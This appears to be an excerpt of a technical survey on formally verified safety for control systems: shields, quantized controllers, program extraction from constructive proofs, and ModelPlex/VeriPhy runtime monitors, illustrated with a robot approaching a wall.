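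The zero is a test result, not a proof about the shielded system. Shi and colleagues verify the linear controller against a model inferred from the environment, but they tune the threshold on simulated runs. With random thresholds, 117 of 1,000 runs were unsafe, more than with no shield. A verified fallback is therefore not enough, because the shield must also switch to it while it can still keep the system safe. The deletion algorithm guarantees a timely switch by construction.

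### Controllers that are finite by design

Many controllers read and produce real numbers, but designers can train them to work with small integers. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained networks whose weights and internal values have only 2 or 3 bits. On five simulated walking and running tasks, these networks scored within the normal variation of 32-bit networks. The inputs needed 3 to 8 bits, depending on the task. The controller rounds its sensor readings and then uses only integer arithmetic, so a checker can reproduce its output exactly, without the rounding analysis that a real-valued network needs.

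*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes a controller that uses no multiplication. It compares each sensor reading with 63 fixed thresholds to produce a string of bits. Two layers of small lookup tables process these bits, and each table reads six bits and returns one. The number of ones in the final layer's output selects the action from another table. These controllers matched ordinary networks on four of the five tasks, but on the fifth they scored 7,500 and the ordinary networks scored 11,500. On a small chip, a decision took 0.02 to 0.03 microseconds.

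The whole controller is a logic circuit, so a SAT solver can analyse it directly. SAT solvers are programs that search for inputs that make a logical formula true. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* to verify robustness and fairness in similar circuits that classify data.

Fewer input bits can make exhaustive checking possible. With 3 bits per input instead of 32, the cruise controller's five inputs allow only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. However, the integer controller for a simulated one-legged hopper reads 11 values at 6 bits each, which makes 2⁶⁶ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 2,000 years.

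Theory suggests that no shortcut works for every network. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the requirements are written in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the output. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory. Since verifying ordinary networks against linear requirements is NP-complete, the result suggested that low precision makes verification harder.

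*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete, even with bit-vector requirements. A violating input is still a short certificate. The PSPACE-hardness result applies when the network has exact fractional weights and the number of bits is a separate input, written in binary. A bit width of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but each number in the network then has a million bits, so a violating input may be too long to be a short certificate. An 8-bit controller for a known chip falls under the NP-complete case.

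### How the number of states grows

These complexity results apply only to the network. A shield must also cover the plant, whose number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give 10¹². Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of states by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) therefore limits its method to low-dimensional systems when the states are continuous.

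The main remedy is to leave out variables that do not affect safety, as in the driving shield, but Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uppaal Coshy* that omitting the wrong variable can make a shield unsound. Their tool merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into a decision tree, which saves storage but happens only after the heavy computation is done.

Changing the variables can help more. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) argues that a rectangular grid often fits the motion badly, and that a coarse grid can be enough in better coordinates. For the robot, the spare distance s = d - v(v-1)/2 is such a coordinate. The safe set has a staircase boundary in d and v, but in s it is the set s ≥ 0.

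### From grid points to a continuum

A grid result by itself does not prove safety at points between grid values. Suppose the true distance is 2.6 cells and the speed is 3. Rounding to the nearest cell gives (3,3), which the table marks as safe. But even the hardest braking reduces the distance to 0.6 and then to -0.4, which is past the wall.

The missing lemma for the robot is monotonicity, which says that if (d, v) is safe and D ≥ d, then (D, v) is safe too. To prove it, apply the same speeds from both starting points. The robot that starts at D is always D - d further from the wall, so it cannot crash if the other one does not. The monitor may therefore round every distance down and use the table's answer. At distance 2.6 and speed 3, it looks up (2,3), which the algorithm deleted. Since the robot moves by whole cells, rounding down before or after a step gives the same cell, so the argument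 holds at every later step.

If speeds are real numbers as well, the monitor must round them up, so it rejects some safe states. At distance 0.5 and speed 1.5, the robot can slow to 0.5, reach the wall exactly and stop. But the monitor rounds this state to (0,2), which is not in the table.

When a function is not monotone, a Lipschitz bound can replace the lemma. A function has Lipschitz bound L if its value changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input. If the grid spacing is h, every point lies within h/2 of a grid point, so a function that is at least Lh/2 at every grid point cannot be negative between them.

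The robot in the earlier example measures distance d in centimetres and must keep its speed N(d) at or below d/0.22. Suppose the network's output, limited to between 0 and 25 cm/s, changes by at most 10 cm/s per centimetre. The limit changes by about 4.55 cm/s per centimetre, so the difference between them changes by at most 14.55 cm/s per centimetre. With grid points every 0.1 cm, the network must stay at least 14.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.73 cm/s below the limit at each point.

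No network can meet this condition at the wall, where the limit is 0. A separate rule can stop the robot within 1 cm of the wall, and from 5.5 cm upwards the cap of 25 cm/s is already safe. Checking the remaining 46 grid points covers every distance from 1 to 5.5 cm. A single bound L has to fit the steepest part of the function, so the margin is larger than necessary elsewhere. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* suggests local Lipschitz estimates to reduce this excess margin.

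The checker needs no Lipschitz bound for a controller that is finite by design, because the controller's output is constant within each input cell. If one cell covers distances from 2.0 to 2.1 cm, the checker runs the controller once and compares the output with the limit at 2.0 cm, about 9.09 cm/s.

For more complicated plants, the checker must find every cell that any point in a given cell can reach. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a grid shield is valid for the continuous system if the transition table includes all of these cells. Computing them exactly is undecidable for the general models their tool accepts, so the tool simulates from evenly spaced points in each cell. This can miss behaviour between those points, so the user must test the finished shield statistically.

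A sound alternative is to draw a box around all the states that a cell can lead to, and treat every cell the box touches as reachable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic-circuit controllers. Its tool, ReachECO, follows boxes forward until one could lead to a crash, then searches backwards for an earlier action to change so that the crash is avoided. It also records regions where no action can prevent a crash, which correspond to the deleted states in the robot example.

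ReachECO was tested on a cruise-control problem with two variables, the gap to the car ahead and the relative speed. After repair, all five trained controllers were certified safe for unlimited time. Repair and verification took about 2 s on average when the tool was given the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. They took about 19 s when it was given only the definition of a collision and tried full braking as the only alternative action.

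The boxes contain all of the plant's true motion, so a certificate is sound, but they also contain extra space, so a failure may be a false alarm. In another test, a simulated car was safe in 1,000 sampled runs, yet verification failed until ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues note that some of these changes may prevent rare crashes that sampling missed, while others may only compensate for boxes that were too large.

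## Extracting a program from a constructive proof

The deletion algorithm finds safe actions by searching every state, so it works only if a computer can list the states. A proof can cover them even when listing them is impossible, and if the proof is constructive, software can turn it into a program that finds a safe action on request.

### How a proof becomes a program

A constructive proof of "for every x there is a y with P(x, y)" contains a method that turns any x into a suitable y, together with a reason why P(x, y) holds. The method is a program, and extraction copies it out of the proof. Each kind of step in the proof has a counterpart in the program:

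| In the proof | In the program |
|---|---|
| "for every x" | an input |
| "there is a y" | an output |
| "A or B" | a flag that records which of the two holds |
| argument by cases | if … then … else |
| induction | a loop or a recursive call |
| use of a lemma | a call to a subroutine |

The classical axiom "A or not A" has no corresponding program, because it doesn't indicate which of the two holds. Existence proofs by contradiction have the same problem, since they can show that assuming there is no safe action leads to a contradiction, but they need not identify a safe action.

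In *Extraction of a computer-certified ODE solver*, Devadze, Flessing and Streif (2021) used Minlog, which checks each step of a proof as a person writes it. Minlog then extracts a program from the finished constructive proof and generates a proof that the program meets its specification.

Rocq, a proof assistant called Coq until 2025, lets the user choose which parts of a proof to keep in the extracted program. *A Coq Formalization of Taylor Models and Power Series* (Park and Thies, 2024) explains that extraction erases whatever is stated in the universe Prop and keeps whatever is stated in Type. A proof that every state has a safe action therefore yields a function from states to actions if "there is a safe action" is stated in Type, but nothing if it is stated in Prop. The argument that the action is safe can stay in Prop, since the running code does not need it. Park and Thies also assume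 "A or not A" in Prop, which lets them reason classically about correctness without affecting the extracted program.

The trusted base includes Rocq's translator from proofs to ordinary code and any changes people make to that code afterwards. Konečný, Park and Thies (2022), in *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory*, extract Haskell code and then add import statements and type conversions by hand. These edits are mechanical, but the proof does not cover them.

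### A controller and a checker for the grid robot

The robot on the grid is d cells from the wall and moving at speed v. Its state is safe when d ≥ v(v-1)/2. The theorem to prove is that every safe state has a next speed w that leads to another safe state.

The shortest proof always brakes. If v = 0, take w = 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise take w = v-1. The new distance is at least

v(v-1)/2 - (v-1) = (v-1)(v-2)/2,

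which is exactly the distance that speed v-1 requires. The extracted controller returns 0 if v is 0 and v-1 otherwise. It is safe, but a robot that starts at rest never moves.

A longer proof tries the speeds v+1, v and v-1 in that order, skips any outside 0 to 3, and takes the first w with d ≥ w(w+1)/2. The search cannot fail, because braking always passes this test. Starting from rest at 10 cells, the extracted controller chooses the speeds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the robot stops exactly at the wall. Both proofs establish the same theorem, so a buyer cannot tell from the theorem alone which controller the robot uses.

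A checker can be extracted from a different theorem, that for every d, v and w, the move is either allowed or not allowed. The constructive proof decides which by comparing whole numbers, which always gives an answer, and the extracted program returns yes or no. The program can do the same jobs as the lookup table, but it stays the same size even if the corridor has 10 million cells, because the proof never lists the states.

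### Real numbers and functions as data

When distances are real numbers, a program can no longer decide every comparison, so the proof must work with approximations. Devadze and colleagues represent a real number by a sequence of rational numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, … and a function M, called a modulus, which gives how far along the sequence to go for a desired precision. For every p, any two terms from position M(p) onwards differ by at most 2⁻ᵖ. For √2, aₙ could be √2 truncated to n decimal places, and M(p) = p would then be a valid modulus.

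The first example of extraction is the theorem that for every real x and every p there is a rational number within 2⁻ᵖ of x. The proof uses the term at position M(p) in the sequence for x, where M is the modulus. The extracted program splits x into its sequence and modulus, computes M(p) and returns that term. For √2 and p = 10, it returns 1.4142135623. A second theorem covers lists of real numbers. Its proof uses the first theorem once for each number, so its program calls the first program once for each number.

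A continuous function also needs a modulus of continuity ω, which gives the input accuracy required for a given output accuracy. For example, squaring magnifies differences at most fourfold on the interval from 0 to 2, so inputs there that differ by at most 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺²⁾ have squares that differ by at most 2⁻ᵖ. The other data for a function are a rule for computing approximate values at rational inputs and a modulus for those approximations.

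The robot's control law v = min(25, d/0.22) has a modulus of continuity, but the rule that jumps from 0 to 25 cm/s at 5.5 cm does not, so a user cannot enter that rule as a continuous function.

### An equation solver from Euler's method

Euler's method approximates the solution of x' = f(t, x) by computing the rate of change at the current point, following a straight line with that slope for a short time, and repeating. Devadze and colleagues proved in Minlog that for every p there is an approximate solution φ whose slope, wherever it exists, differs from f(t, φ(t)) by at most 2⁻ᵖ. They assume that f has a modulus of continuity, that its size is at most C in some region around the starting point, and that the time span is short enough for φ to stay in that region.

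The proof gives the recipe for the program:

1. Use the modulus of f to find a q such that f changes by at most 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾ when the time and the state each change by at most 2⁻q.
2. Divide the time span into steps so short that neither the time nor the state can change by more than 2⁻q in one step. The bound C makes this possible.
3. At the start of each step, compute a rational slope within 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾ of f and follow it to the end of the step.

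Rounding the slope contributes an error of at most 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾, and the change in f during the step adds at most the same amount, so the total is at most 2⁻ᵖ. For x' = x with x(0) = 1, C = 2 and p = 10, the recipe gives q = 11 and steps no longer than 2⁻¹², so reaching t = 1/2 takes at least 2,048 steps.

A user normally cares about how far the approximate solution is from the true one, rather than the error in its slope. If f has Lipschitz bound L in x, this distance after time T is at most 2⁻ᵖ(e^(LT) - 1)/L. Devadze and colleagues took this bound, and the existence and uniqueness of the exact solution, from a pen-and-paper textbook proof, so Minlog certifies the accuracy of the slope but not the distance from the true solution.

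The program extracted directly from the proof was too slow to use. Its formula for each step uses the result of the previous step twice, so evaluating it directly doubles the work at every step, and 2,048 steps would need about 2²⁰⁴⁸ calls. Devadze and colleagues wrote a second version that works like an ordinary loop and proved in Minlog that it gives the same results. They also shortened the fractions that represent real numbers and moved rational arithmetic from Minlog to the programming language Scheme. The move to Scheme made the program faster but added Scheme's arithmetic to the trusted base.

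### Three seconds, ten minutes, half an hour

For x' = x at t = 1/2, the extracted solver took 3 seconds to produce two correct decimal digits. Devadze and colleagues report about 10 minutes for the same problem with an earlier development in Coq. The solver's answer, 55317227/33554432, is about 1.64858, and the true value √e is about 1.64872. The error of 0.00014 is below the pen-and-paper bound of 0.00063 for p = 10.

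The other example goes once around a circle, following x' = -y and y' = x from the point (1, 0). The computation took about 30 minutes and 26,000 evaluations of f. The computed end point is about (1.0008, 0.0002), again with two correct digits.

The guaranteed accuracy for the circle is much lower than the accuracy of the computed result. With 26,000 evaluations, each step is about 2⁻¹² long, which corresponds to p = 10. With L = 1 and T = 2π, the error bound is 2⁻¹⁰(e^(2π) - 1), or about 0.52. A bound below 0.005 would need p = 17 and 128 times as many steps, which would take more than two and a half days at the same speed.

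The exponential in this bound is a serious problem for control systems that react quickly. If L = 10, the factor e^(LT) is about 5 × 10²¹ over the 5 seconds of the cruise-control requirement, and the recipe would need more than 10²³ steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

A controller that must act every 0.22 seconds could not wait 3 seconds for a predicted trajectory. But Devadze and colleagues point out that while engineers often need trajectories to design and verify a controller, the controller itself may be much simpler and never compute one.

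### Other proofs, other solvers

The earlier Coq development, which Spitters carried out with Evgeny Makarov and describes in *The Picard Algorithm for Ordinary Differential Equations in Coq* (2014), started from a different proof, that of Picard's theorem. This proof rewrites the differential equation as x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, x(s)) ds. It starts with the constant function x(0), substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. For x' = x with x(0) = 1, the successive values at t = 1/2 are 1, 1.5, 1.625, 1.6458 and 1.6484. Under the theorem's assumptions, each round brings any two candidate functions closer together, so the process converges to the only solution.

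The program has to approximate an integral in every round. Spitters notes that the number of points this requires grows exponentially with the number of correct digits. Two more digits take ten times as many points with the rectangle rule, but only about three times as many with Simpson's rule, which fits curves instead of flat steps. In 2014, Simpson's rule was still listed as future work.

How a program stores numbers matters as much as which proof it comes from. According to *Coq Repository at Nijmegen*, CoRN, the Coq library used in the Picard work, began with proofs of major theorems, and efficient computation came later. In *Computer certified efficient exact reals in Coq*, Krebbers and Spitters (2011) replaced general fractions with whole numbers times powers of two and made the basic operations over 100 times faster. Their version computed 2,000 decimals of e¹⁰⁰⁰ within 10 seconds,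 where the previous limit was about 10 decimals. The Picard program had not yet switched to these numbers in 2014, so its 10 minutes may be partly due to the older representation.

Park and Thies chose a proof that suits high precision. Their solver, extracted from Rocq to Haskell, computes a power series for the solution near the current point, evaluates it a short time later and repeats the process from there. Higher precision requires more terms of the series but no more steps, whereas each additional binary digit doubles the number of steps in Euler's method. The steps can still be shorter than necessary: for y' = 1 + y² from y = 0, the proof allows a step of 1/8, although the series converges up to π/2, about 1.57. Park and Thies attribute this to a coarse bound in the proof and expect a better one to make the program drastically faster.

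Their solver handles only one equation at a time, which excludes even a vehicle described by its distance and speed. Thies (2026) removed this restriction in *Computing Solutions for Systems of Multivariate Ordinary Differential Equations in Rocq*. The new development computes the series for systems of several equations, proves explicit bounds on the error from cutting the series short, and includes a faster variant that uses interval arithmetic.

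These Haskell programs run on AERN, an existing library for exact real computation, so their correctness depends on AERN's basic operations. Park and Thies report that the extracted programs run about as fast as handwritten AERN programs. *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024) explains that this code represents a real number as a sequence of shrinking intervals and a comparison as a sequence of answers that may stay undecided forever. The robot's two-threshold test then amounts to running "d > 5.5" and "d < 6.0" side by side until one succeeds.

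Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper's *ROSCoq* (2015) is a framework for writing robot programs in Coq that compute with CoRN's exact reals. The user writes axioms for the laws of motion and for the imperfections of the sensors and motors, then proves properties of the program and the machine together. Anand and Knepper used it to program a small physical robot that drives on wheels to requested positions, and they proved correctness properties of the system. They wrote the program first and proved it correct afterwards, instead of extracting it from an existence theorem.

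### What control theory gives up

An equation solver covers only part of the textbook mathematics that control engineers use. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (Osinenko, 2026) treats other parts in the tradition of Errett Bishop, who rebuilt analysis so that every existence claim comes with a computation. In this setting, some familiar objects cannot be constructed exactly.

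An optimal control policy may not be computable, even when the optimal value is. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left in 10 seconds or on the right in 10 + x seconds, where x is a real number close to 0. The best time, min(10, 10 + x), is computable, but the best route is not, because it depends on the sign of x. When x = 0, both routes are best, and Osinenko names this kind of non-uniqueness as a reason that no stable computation of an optimal policy may exist. A program can instead compute both times to within 0.05 seconds and take the route with the lower result, which is at most 0.1 seconds slower than the best.

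Exact switching surfaces cause similar trouble. Many controllers change behaviour when the state crosses a surface, and a simulation may be unable to locate the crossing exactly. The rate of change jumps at such a surface, so textbooks often allow a set of possible rates there, an approach named after Aleksei Filippov. A solver must then select one rate from the set, and the selection rule may not be computable. Osinenko uses approximate solutions with certified errors instead of exact ones, along with certificates for controllers that hold their output between readings.

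The replacements are finite data that a program can store. For example, Osinenko calls a finite list of points in a set an ε-net if every point of the set lies within ε of a point on the list. The distance from the robot to the nearest listed point is then at least the distance to the set, and at most ε more. If the set is an obstacle and ε is 0.5 cm, a program can subtract 0.5 cm from the computed distance and never overestimate how far the robot is from the obstacle.

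Engineers design robust controllers to handle disturbances in the plant and its signals. Osinenko argues that this does not automatically settle whether a program can compute the objects in the proof. When the robot chooses a route, for example, perfect sensors and a perfect model would not help a program decide the sign of x.

### Telling the obstacles apart

Any of three obstacles can keep a project from extracting a useful program from a safety proof, and each needs a different remedy.

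Extraction fails when the proof has to decide exactly whether a real number is at least 0, or when it uses a function with no modulus of continuity. The claim itself then has to change, usually by adding a margin, because a faster computer or a cleverer proof of the same claim cannot help.

An extracted program can be correct but too slow. The theorem doesn't have to change, because a different proof may contain a faster algorithm, as with Euler's method and power series, or a different representation of numbers may help. The improvements by Krebbers and Spitters and by Devadze and colleagues suggest that much of the slowness in early work was avoidable. The exponential growth of the error bound is harder to avoid, because it comes from the method of analysis rather than from the code.

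A classical theorem can lack computational content because its proof obtains an object by contradiction or by an argument that gives no way to compute it. For example, Osinenko notes that the common step of picking a convergent subsequence from an infinite sequence does not specify which finite stage a program should use.

A classical theorem blocks extraction only if the program needs an object whose existence the theorem establishes. For their extracted equation solvers, Park and Thies, like Devadze and colleagues, assumed that an exact solution exists instead of formally proving it. The assumption is in Prop, so extraction erases it, and a classical proof would be enough to replace it. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) now provides classical existence and uniqueness theorems in Rocq. Connecting these theorems to Park and Thies's solver would still take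 work, because Park and Thies define their own type of real numbers and found existing classical libraries difficult to use directly.

### Bounds from classical proofs

Even when a program needs something from a classical theorem, it may be possible to recover a bound or an algorithm from the proof. The branch of logic that does this is called proof mining, and Ulrich Kohlenbach's *Applied Proof Theory* (2008) is the standard account. Suppose a classical proof shows that for every x there is a whole number n with A(x, n), and that a program can test A. The program could find n by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians can also transform many classical proofs to obtain a bound on n, so the user knows in advance how long the search can take.

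A robot starts 100 cm from a wall, never reverses and never passes the wall. By a classical theorem, its distance from the wall converges to some final value. No program can compute from these facts alone a time after which the robot stays within 1 cm of that value, because the robot may pause for an hour and then drive on. But a program can compute a bound for a weaker statement. If time is divided into 2.2-second periods, the robot must move less than 1 cm in at least one of the first 101 periods, which end within 223 seconds. Otherwise it would travel at least 101 cm and pass the wall.

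Proof mining can also recover some exact optima. If the best control value is unique, proof mining can often extract, from a classical proof of uniqueness, an estimate of how close a nearly optimal value must be to the best one. For the cost (u - 3)², any u whose cost is within 0.01 of the minimum lies within 0.1 of the best value, 3. A program can then locate the optimum to any accuracy by searching finite grids. No such estimate exists for the two routes around the obstacle when x = 0, because left and right are both optimal.

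Specialists usually do this analysis by hand, and the bounds can be far from tight. The analysis also does not cover every kind of claim. For example, a classical proof that some controller setting keeps the drug level below its limit at every future time may not give a way to find that setting, because no finite test can confirm a claim about all future times.

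## Deriving a runtime monitor from a proof about the physical system

The safety proof behind a runtime monitor can use classical reasoning freely, because the running program only evaluates a few inequalities taken from the model and its invariants. Program extraction, by contrast, needs a proof whose steps a computer can carry out.

### The robot as a logical formula

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for programs that combine computation with physical motion. Besides ordinary assignments such as v := 0, its programs contain these statements:

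| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `v := *` | gives v any real value |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true and discards the run otherwise |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α*` | runs α any number of times, including zero |
| `{x' = f(x) & Q}` | follows the differential equation for any length of time while Q holds |

Bohrer and colleagues describe the robot that must not hit a wall as follows:

```
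ctrl  = ((?d ≥ εV; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V) ∪ v := 0); t := 0
plant = {d' = -v, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε}
```

The clock t restarts at each decision and limits the motion to ε seconds. The safety theorem is `φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0`, where φ is the assumption that d, V and ε are nonnegative at the start. The square brackets mean "after every run".

To prove it in KeYmaera X, the user supplies a loop invariant, here d ≥ 0. The proof must establish three facts: φ implies the invariant, the invariant implies safety, and one pass through ctrl and plant preserves the invariant. Proving the last fact requires a second invariant, d ≥ v(ε - t), that holds throughout the motion. This is the same condition as in the robot's certificate, where d - v(ε - t) is never negative.

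A theorem about all runs of a model can hold merely because the model leaves out some runs. If the modeller forgot the branch `v := 0`, no run would get past the first test within 5.5 cm of the wall. The model would then permit no action there, but the theorem would still be provable. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues advise modellers to avoid such gaps between branches. Reviewers of a dL proof should check that the controller always has an allowed action.

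### From the model to an arithmetic test

The theorem is about ctrl, but the robot runs some other program, perhaps a neural network. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for checking at runtime that the system's behaviour fits the proved model. It first rules out two simpler checks. Testing the safety condition d ≥ 0 detects a crash only after it has happened. Testing the loop invariant is also too late, because the proof doesn't cover any action taken from a state outside the invariant.

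The monitor instead compares the state before a decision with the state after it. Let d, v and t be the values before, and d⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ the values after. In dL, angle brackets mean "after at least one run", so the decision fits the model if

⟨ctrl⟩(d = d⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺).

Evaluating this directly would mean searching through the possible runs of ctrl. ModelPlex uses the theorem prover to turn it into plain arithmetic beforehand:

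1. The choice ∪ becomes "or".
2. In the driving branch, the first test becomes d ≥ εV. The statement `v := *` becomes "there is a v with 0 ≤ v ≤ V and v = v⁺". Only v⁺ itself can satisfy this, so the condition simplifies to 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V.
3. The stopping branch becomes v⁺ = 0.
4. The assignment t := 0 becomes t⁺ = 0. Since ctrl never changes d, the formula also contains d⁺ = d.

Leaving out the conditions on the constants, the robot's controller test is

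((d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d.

The slow reasoning happens once, before the robot moves. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic is always true can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. KeYmaera X also produces a proof that every decision the monitor accepts fits the model. The monitor may still reject some decisions that the model permits, because the derivation may replace a condition with a stricter one.

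A person could write the robot's test by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer show that it is easy to make mistakes. If the test covers the motion as well as the decision, its clock condition must be 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, because the clock keeps running after the program resets it with t := 0. Copying the reset into the test as t⁺ = 0 would be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the derivation can be fully automatic for loops of the form ctrl; plant if they contain no nested loops and the differential equations are solvable.

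### What a failed test means

The plant test checks the physical side of the model. When the controller wakes, the monitor has a new distance d⁺ and the time t⁺ since the last decision. The model predicts exactly d⁺ = d - vt⁺, but real sensors would violate that equation almost every time. Bohrer and colleagues therefore use the invariant from the safety proof:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε - t⁺).

Suppose the robot drives at 25 cm/s from 30 cm and wakes after 0.2 s. The model predicts a distance of 25 cm, but the test requires only 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 cm. If somebody has pushed the obstacle to 10 cm from the robot, the test still passes, because the controller's rule works just as well from there. If the robot wakes after 0.25 s, the test fails at every distance, because the proof covers delays of at most 0.22 s.

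If the controller test fails, the proposed action has not been proved safe. The robot has not acted on it yet, so the monitor substitutes an action that has been proved safe, and the guarantee still holds. If the plant test fails, the physical system has not behaved as the model predicted. The robot may already be too close to the wall, and no action is then proved safe. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent plant test failures as a sign that the model needs revision.

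Both tests use only readings taken at the wakes, so an obstacle could swing into the robot's path and out again within 0.2 s without either test failing. No guarantee between readings is possible without a limit on how far the real motion can differ from the model, so Mitsch and Platzer assume one. ModelPlex can then derive a further test, the prediction monitor, which checks whether any deviation within that limit could make the proposed action unsafe before the next decision. For example, if the robot's true speed could exceed the commanded speed by 2 cm/s, driving at 25 cm/s would require a distance of 27 × 0.22 = 5.94 cm instead of 5.5 cm.

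### From the tests to a running program

VeriPhy automates the remaining steps from a proved dL model to machine code. It first checks the safety proof in KeYmaera X, then combines the two tests into a program called a sandbox:

1. Read the constants and the first sensor values, and check the starting assumptions.
2. Get a proposed action from the untrusted controller.
3. If the proposal passes the controller test, send it to the motors. Otherwise, send the fallback action.
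4. Read the sensors again and apply the plant test.
5. If the plant test passes, go back to step 2. Otherwise, leave the loop and report a violation.

KeYmaera X proves automatically that every run of the sandbox ends in a safe state. The proof requires the fallback to pass the controller test from every state in the invariant. The robot's fallback, v = 0, always passes.

The sandbox still computes with real numbers, so its formulas are not obviously executable, as *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* notes. VeriPhy replaces each real number with two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound, and uses special values for infinity when a result is too large. A comparison then returns true, false, or, if the intervals overlap, unknown. Bohrer and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that every "true" or "false" answer is also correct for the real numbers inside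 the intervals.

In the last stage, VeriPhy generates the sandbox as a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof. The compiler turns the program into code for ARM or x64 processors. The program reaches the outside world through six functions, including ones that read the sensors, drive the motors and call the untrusted controller. The user has to write these functions correctly, following about 150 lines of formal specification. The program also frees unused memory after every cycle, because an unpredictable pause to free it later could delay the next wake beyond ε.

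The resulting theorem applies to the machine code. If the starting assumptions hold, the external functions behave as specified, and the program neither reports a violation nor runs out of memory, the robot is in a safe state.

### A comparison with three answers

The robot's sensor may be off by 3 cm either way, so a reading of r cm means the true distance d is between r - 3 and r + 3 cm. The comparison d ≥ 5.5 cm is therefore true for readings of at least 8.5 cm, where the lower bound is at least 5.5 cm, and false for readings below 2.5 cm, where the upper bound is less than 5.5 cm. For readings in between, the answer is unknown.

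| Reading | True distance | d ≥ 5.5 cm | If the network proposes 20 cm/s | If it proposes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 7 to 13 cm | true | drive | stop |
| 6 cm | 3 to 9 cm | unknown | brake | stop |
| 2 cm | -1 to 5 cm | false | brake | stop |

At a reading of 6 cm, the driving half of the controller test is unknown. If the network proposes 20 cm/s, the other half, v⁺ = 0, is false, so the "or" is unknown. The sandbox treats unknown as false and brakes. If the network proposes 0, v⁺ = 0 is true, so the "or" is true at any distance. The robot therefore drives only when the reading is at least 8.5 cm, as in the hand proof.

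VeriPhy's own implementation instead stored each reading as an interval of zero width, which treated the sensor as exact, and left the physical safety margin to cover the error. Bohrer and colleagues say that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor uncertainty. The clause d⁺ = d would then need separate treatment, because two intervals can overlap even when the numbers inside them differ.

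With exact readings, the robot's comparisons come out unknown only if the arithmetic overflows, which almost never happens. The robot measures speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres, so εV is exactly 250 × 220 = 55,000. Sums and products of whole numbers need no rounding, and the largest distance in the experiment, 75 cm, fits into 20 of the 32 bits.

Another way to handle the error is to include it in the model before proving anything. The robot's driving test would become r - 3 ≥ εV, and the safety proof would need to hold for every true distance within 3 cm of r. Mitsch and Platzer do this for a water tank with an inexact level sensor, a drifting clock and an imprecise valve. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method so that the derived monitors tolerate any sensor error and actuator disturbance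 within stated bounds.

According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools outside this line of work that monitor streams of sensor data do not account for measurement uncertainty and can give verdicts with false confidence, while interval methods are too pessimistic. Suppose a robot's distance sensor has a constant error of up to 3 cm and reads 20 cm, then 15 cm. The error cancels when the readings are subtracted, so the robot moved exactly 5 cm. Interval arithmetic instead subtracts the range 12 to 18 cm from the range 17 to 23 cm, which gives a movement of anywhere from -1 to 11 cm. Zonotopes, which are sets that record how quantities depend on shared errors, can avoid this loss of precision.

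### The trials and the trusted base

Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at speeds from 10 to 25 cm/s. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 ms, mostly because of the distance sensor's slow Python driver rather than the monitor.

A correct controller drove at the chosen speed, stopped near the obstacle and never triggered the fallback. A faulty controller sped up to 25 cm/s close to the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped near its final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. In simulation, runs with small disturbances passed the plant test, while runs with large disturbances or a malicious obstacle failed it.

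These trials show that the tests are fast enough and don't stop the robot unnecessarily, but a few straight-line drives add little to the safety proof.

The safety proofs of the sandboxes are about 200,000 steps long. To avoid relying on KeYmaera X, Bohrer and colleagues export each proof to a separate checker that they verified in Isabelle/HOL. The compiled checker confirms the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

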